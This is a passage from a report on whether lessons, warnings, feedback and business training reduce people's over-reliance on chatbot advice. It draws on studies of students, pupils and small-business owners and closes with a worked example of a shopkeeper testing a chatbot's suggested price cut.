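Across both groups, students used 52.1% of the wrong answers. The trial was too small to rule out an effect of the lesson on this rate, since the interval includes both a large improvement and a moderate worsening. The rise in rejected right answers is clearer, but its size is very uncertain.

Overall, students who read the lesson made the appropriate choice 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. The gap would be wider with a more accurate chatbot. If ChatGPT had been right 80% of the time and the students had behaved the same way, the figures would be 61% and 74%.

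The students also usually failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. They found it in only 22 of 69 cases, although the puzzles were meant for children four or five years younger.

Puppart and Aru cite earlier short lessons that worked. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, so brevity alone can't explain why the Estonian lesson failed. But earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may treat ChatGPT differently.

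### Do warnings work better?

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) compared AI users who were warned that the AI could make mistakes with users who were not. Participants imagined that they were doctors and decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, which depended only on whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI whose mistakes were all of the same type, then 25 more without advice.

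In the first experiment, with 175 university students, some participants read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others read that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest got no figure. The two figures mean the same thing, but stressing the errors did more to reduce how often people followed wrong advice. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistake when they worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors also made participants less likely to repeat the mistake.

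A third experiment added a group that never had the AI's help. This group made fewer errors than the AI users, even though the warning gave the AI users some protection. The task was easy enough for people to do well alone, so they had little to gain from the AI. An owner who knows her trade could likewise have little to gain from asking a chatbot about her regular customers. If it often recommends discounts, she might keep offering them after she stops asking it.

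TRR 318, a German research programme, reports on another study, in which Peters and Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Encouraging participants to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it. Such encouragement may lead people to reject good advice too, as happened with the Estonian lesson.

### Which mistakes are worth teaching?

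A more specific lesson would tell people which questions a chatbot tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for choosing what to teach:

coverage = wrong answers of this kind / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers of this kind / right answers of this kind

Suppose an owner asks a chatbot 100 questions and it gets 20 wrong. Sixteen of the questions are multi-step tax calculations, and it gets ten of these wrong. The coverage, or the share of all mistakes that are in these calculations, is 10/20, or 50%. The error ratio, or wrong answers to right ones within them, is 10/6, or about 1.7. If the owner stops using the chatbot for these calculations, she avoids ten mistakes and gives up only six right answers. A warning about "difficult questions" might cover more of the mistakes,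 but it would be too vague for her to use.

Newer models may have fewer error patterns to teach users about. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5-turbo, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the newer GPT-4o, which accounted for 11.2%. An owner who had memorised the older model's weaknesses would have to update her list, and even the updated list would not cover most of the newer model's errors.

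In an earlier study, teaching people about patterns in an LLM's mistakes did not make them more accurate when they answered questions with its help. Stringham and colleagues instead measured whether people could predict when the model would fail, and found that teaching improved their predictions. Both results can be true because people who recognise a doubtful answer may still not know the right one. Lessons on AI's mistakes may therefore be most useful to owners who can ask someone else.

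### Practice with real answers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani et al., 2026) tested a longer lesson on French pupils aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, pupils learned how LLMs work and discussed faulty answers. In small groups, they then predicted whether a question would get a good answer, asked it, judged the answer and revised the question if necessary.

Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information, so the answer was likely to be generic or incomplete.

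| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils accepted almost as many of the complete questions as untrained pupils did, so the training did not seem to make them distrust everything. Untrained pupils tended to score lower when they replaced a complete question with their own, but workshop pupils did not.

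These results are promising, but school timetables, not random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, and nobody checked whether the habits lasted beyond two days. The workshop also did not teach pupils to verify facts against outside sources. A shopkeeper who gets generic advice may improve it by asking a follow-up question, but a chatbot that has the wrong tax rate may repeat the error in its next answer.

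A long course is not guaranteed to prevent over-reliance either. The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of AI training and still made more mistakes when the advice was faulty.

People may be more likely to use the parts of a course that give them exact steps. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 87 university and college educators who built chatbots during an online course. The educators used the parts of instructions that came with a template but rarely used the strategies that came without one. They tested ordinary questions but missed 74% of the ways users later tried to misuse the chatbots. Telling an owner to "write down what the item costs before asking about its price" may therefore be more useful than telling them to "think critically".

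Such guidance can be cheap to provide. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomised experiments with an AI study assistant at a Chilean university. One only encouraged students to use the assistant, while the other gave them guidance. According to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, the guidance was mainly structured prompts sent by email and through the course website, and it improved learning. This does not show that students rejected more wrong answers.

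### Learning which answers were wrong

Feedback may be the most useful part of training. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied less on a consistently unhelpful LLM when they learned the right answers, but did not clearly adjust without this feedback. In the last rounds without feedback, LLMs changed people's minds 89% of the time when they had been unsure of their answers and 44% when they had been confident. Reliance fell to about chance, 21%, only among people who had feedback and were already very confident.

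Shaw and Nave also found that people rejected more wrong answers when they received feedback, but the study combined the feedback with a bonus. Together, the experiments suggest that people learn little from using a chatbot unless they find out when it was wrong. Business owners often don't find out, because monthly revenue varies too much to reveal a single mistake.

A training course could supply the missing feedback. For example, a trainer could show owners ten chatbot answers about a shop like theirs, five right and five wrong, and ask which they would follow. Including right answers would help the trainer spot owners who reject everything. The trainer would then reveal the right answers and explain how an owner could have found each mistake. No study in this report tested such a course with owners or examined whether people stay careful once the feedback stops.

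Asking people how much they learned is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played an LLM in training rated their own AI literacy higher than a comparison group did. Their trust in AI fell by 0.43 points, but the comparison group's also fell, by 0.37 points. The Estonian students felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT after the lesson, yet they rejected more of its correct answers. In France, pupils' opinions of their own abilities did not predict how they handled the chatbot.

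### An online course for owners in Chile

Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, registered a trial that is more relevant to small firms. They surveyed about 900 users of a Chilean platform that offers free courses to owners of very small businesses. Half would be invited to a short online course on generative AI, and the rest would get access after the final survey. The course teaches marketing, inventory, record-keeping and financial planning through examples of how to write prompts, so it covers both how to use the tool and how to run a business.

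The course was due to start in October 2025, with surveys about two and six months later, and the trial was due to end on 1 October 2026. The registration, last updated in October 2025, contains no results. The researchers planned to measure AI use, the sophistication of owners' prompts, business practices, revenue and profit. They did not list over-reliance as an outcome, so an owner who wrote sophisticated prompts but followed every answer could count as a success as long as her profits did not fall.

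If profits rise, the trial will not show whether owners benefited from AI or from better records, because no group takes the business course without AI. Low attendance could also hide a benefit. If a third of those invited take the course and each gains 0.3 standard deviations, the average gain among everyone invited is 0.1. The trial could easily fail to detect a gain that small, because with 450 owners in each group and no adjustment for earlier results, the 95% interval extends about 0.13 standard deviations either side of the estimate.

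*The Effect of Beliefs on Generative-AI Adoption by Entrepreneurs* (2025), another registered trial by the same researchers, will measure AI use and firm performance when some owners learn about AI's potential as a business consultant. This information might help owners who ignore a useful tool, but it could also make others trust AI's advice too much.

### Does business training help?

Otis and colleagues attribute the gap between stronger and weaker Kenyan owners to which suggestions they chose and carried out. If that is right, owners may need business training more than AI training. For example, a shopkeeper who can calculate her margin can reject a harmful discount without knowing how an LLM works.

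The evidence for ordinary business training is mixed enough that the economist David McKenzie subtitled a 2020 review "Reassessing the Evidence for 'Training Doesn't Work'". The review cited by the Kenyan trial's researchers reports an average profit gain of about 10%, which individual trials can easily miss. If firms' monthly profits average $200 with a standard deviation of $150, a 10% gain is $20, or 0.13 standard deviations. A trial of 600 such firms would detect that gain only about 37% of the time.

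Average results can also hide losses for some owners, as they did in the Kenyan trial. In *The Profits of Wisdom*, Bardasi, Gassier and colleagues tested business training in Tanzania and found that a basic version changed neither business practices nor results. Owners who received an enhanced version adopted more new practices, but their revenue and profit did not rise on average. Experienced owners benefited, while revenue fell among those with little experience. Advice can therefore help some owners and hurt others even when it doesn't come from AI, and adding business training to a chatbot might not help the owners who most need it.

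Some owners may know what to do but lack the money. Martínez, Puentes and Ruiz-Tagle (2018), in *The Effects of Micro-entrepreneurship Programs on Labor Market Performance*, studied a Chilean programme that gave low-income people business training, plus equipment or other assets. Over 45 months, it improved business practices, employment and income from work. *Micro entrepreneurship support programme in Chile* specifies 60 hours of training and about $600 in assets. Because participants received both, these gains don't show that training alone works.

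### Testing an idea before acting on it

Another kind of training teaches founders to treat an idea as a prediction that could be wrong. Camuffo, Cordova, Gambardella and Spina tested this training in a randomised trial, published in 2020 as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*. According to the registration of a later Tanzanian trial, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurship and Innovation*, earlier work shows that entrepreneurs make better decisions when they test their ideas with data.

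The Tanzanian trial in *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2025) compared two courses for agribusiness entrepreneurs. One taught them to collect evidence about their ideas, while the other taught them to work out why an idea should succeed before collecting evidence. Entrepreneurs who took the second course earned more revenue and profit. They also made more coordinated changes to both their basic business model and daily operations. Both groups received training, so the comparison does not show how either would have done without it.

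Neither trial measured reliance on AI, and the Tanzanian trial ended in August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The habit should still help with a chatbot's suggestions, because an owner can test a suggestion without judging from the text whether it is right.

### A two-week test of a price cut

Take the shopkeeper who buys an item for 80 shillings, sells it for 100 and sells about 50 in two weeks. A chatbot suggests cutting the price to 90. She could test the suggestion as follows:

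1. She writes down why it should work. If customers have left for a cheaper shop nearby, some of them should come back. If they left because she closes too early, the discount will mostly go to people who would have bought anyway.
2. She works out how many she has to sell. Her margin falls from 20 shillings to 10, so she needs to sell 100 items to earn the same profit.
3. She decides before starting that she will restore the old price if she sells fewer than 100.
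4. She cuts the price of this one item for two weeks and counts the sales. She also counts sales of a similar item at its usual price, in case the whole shop is having a good fortnight.

If she sells 65, her revenue from the item rises from 5,000 to 5,850 shillings, but her profit falls from 1,000 to 650, so the test has cost her 350 shillings. Keeping the discount for a year with the same result would have cost her about 9,100. The test would still count as following wrong advice in the over-reliance rate, but the damage is much smaller.

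Two weeks are enough here because the discount has to double her sales to pay for itself. If customers buy independently, the number sold typically varies by about the square root of the average, or eight items when the average is 65, so she would almost never sell 100 by luck.

She could not measure a smaller change so well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sales, she needs the rise to be about

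2.8 × √(average sales before + average sales during the test)

which means an increase from 50 to 82, or 64%. If the item cost her 52 shillings instead of 80, she would break even at about 63 sales. A count of 60 or 66 would then tell her very little about whether the discount was profitable, and she would need a longer test. Real sales usually vary more than this formula assumes, because of paydays, holidays and weather.

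The test can also mislead her if customers stock up. They may buy two packets of soap during the discount and none the following month, so she should keep counting sales after the price goes back up. Others may switch from a more profitable brand, which she would notice only by counting that brand too. Two weeks may also be too short for a competitor to respond or for new customers to become regulars.

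This method works for decisions she can reverse cheaply and whose results she can count. She can't use a two-week trial to test advice about a tax deadline or dismissing an employee, so she still has to check such advice before following it.
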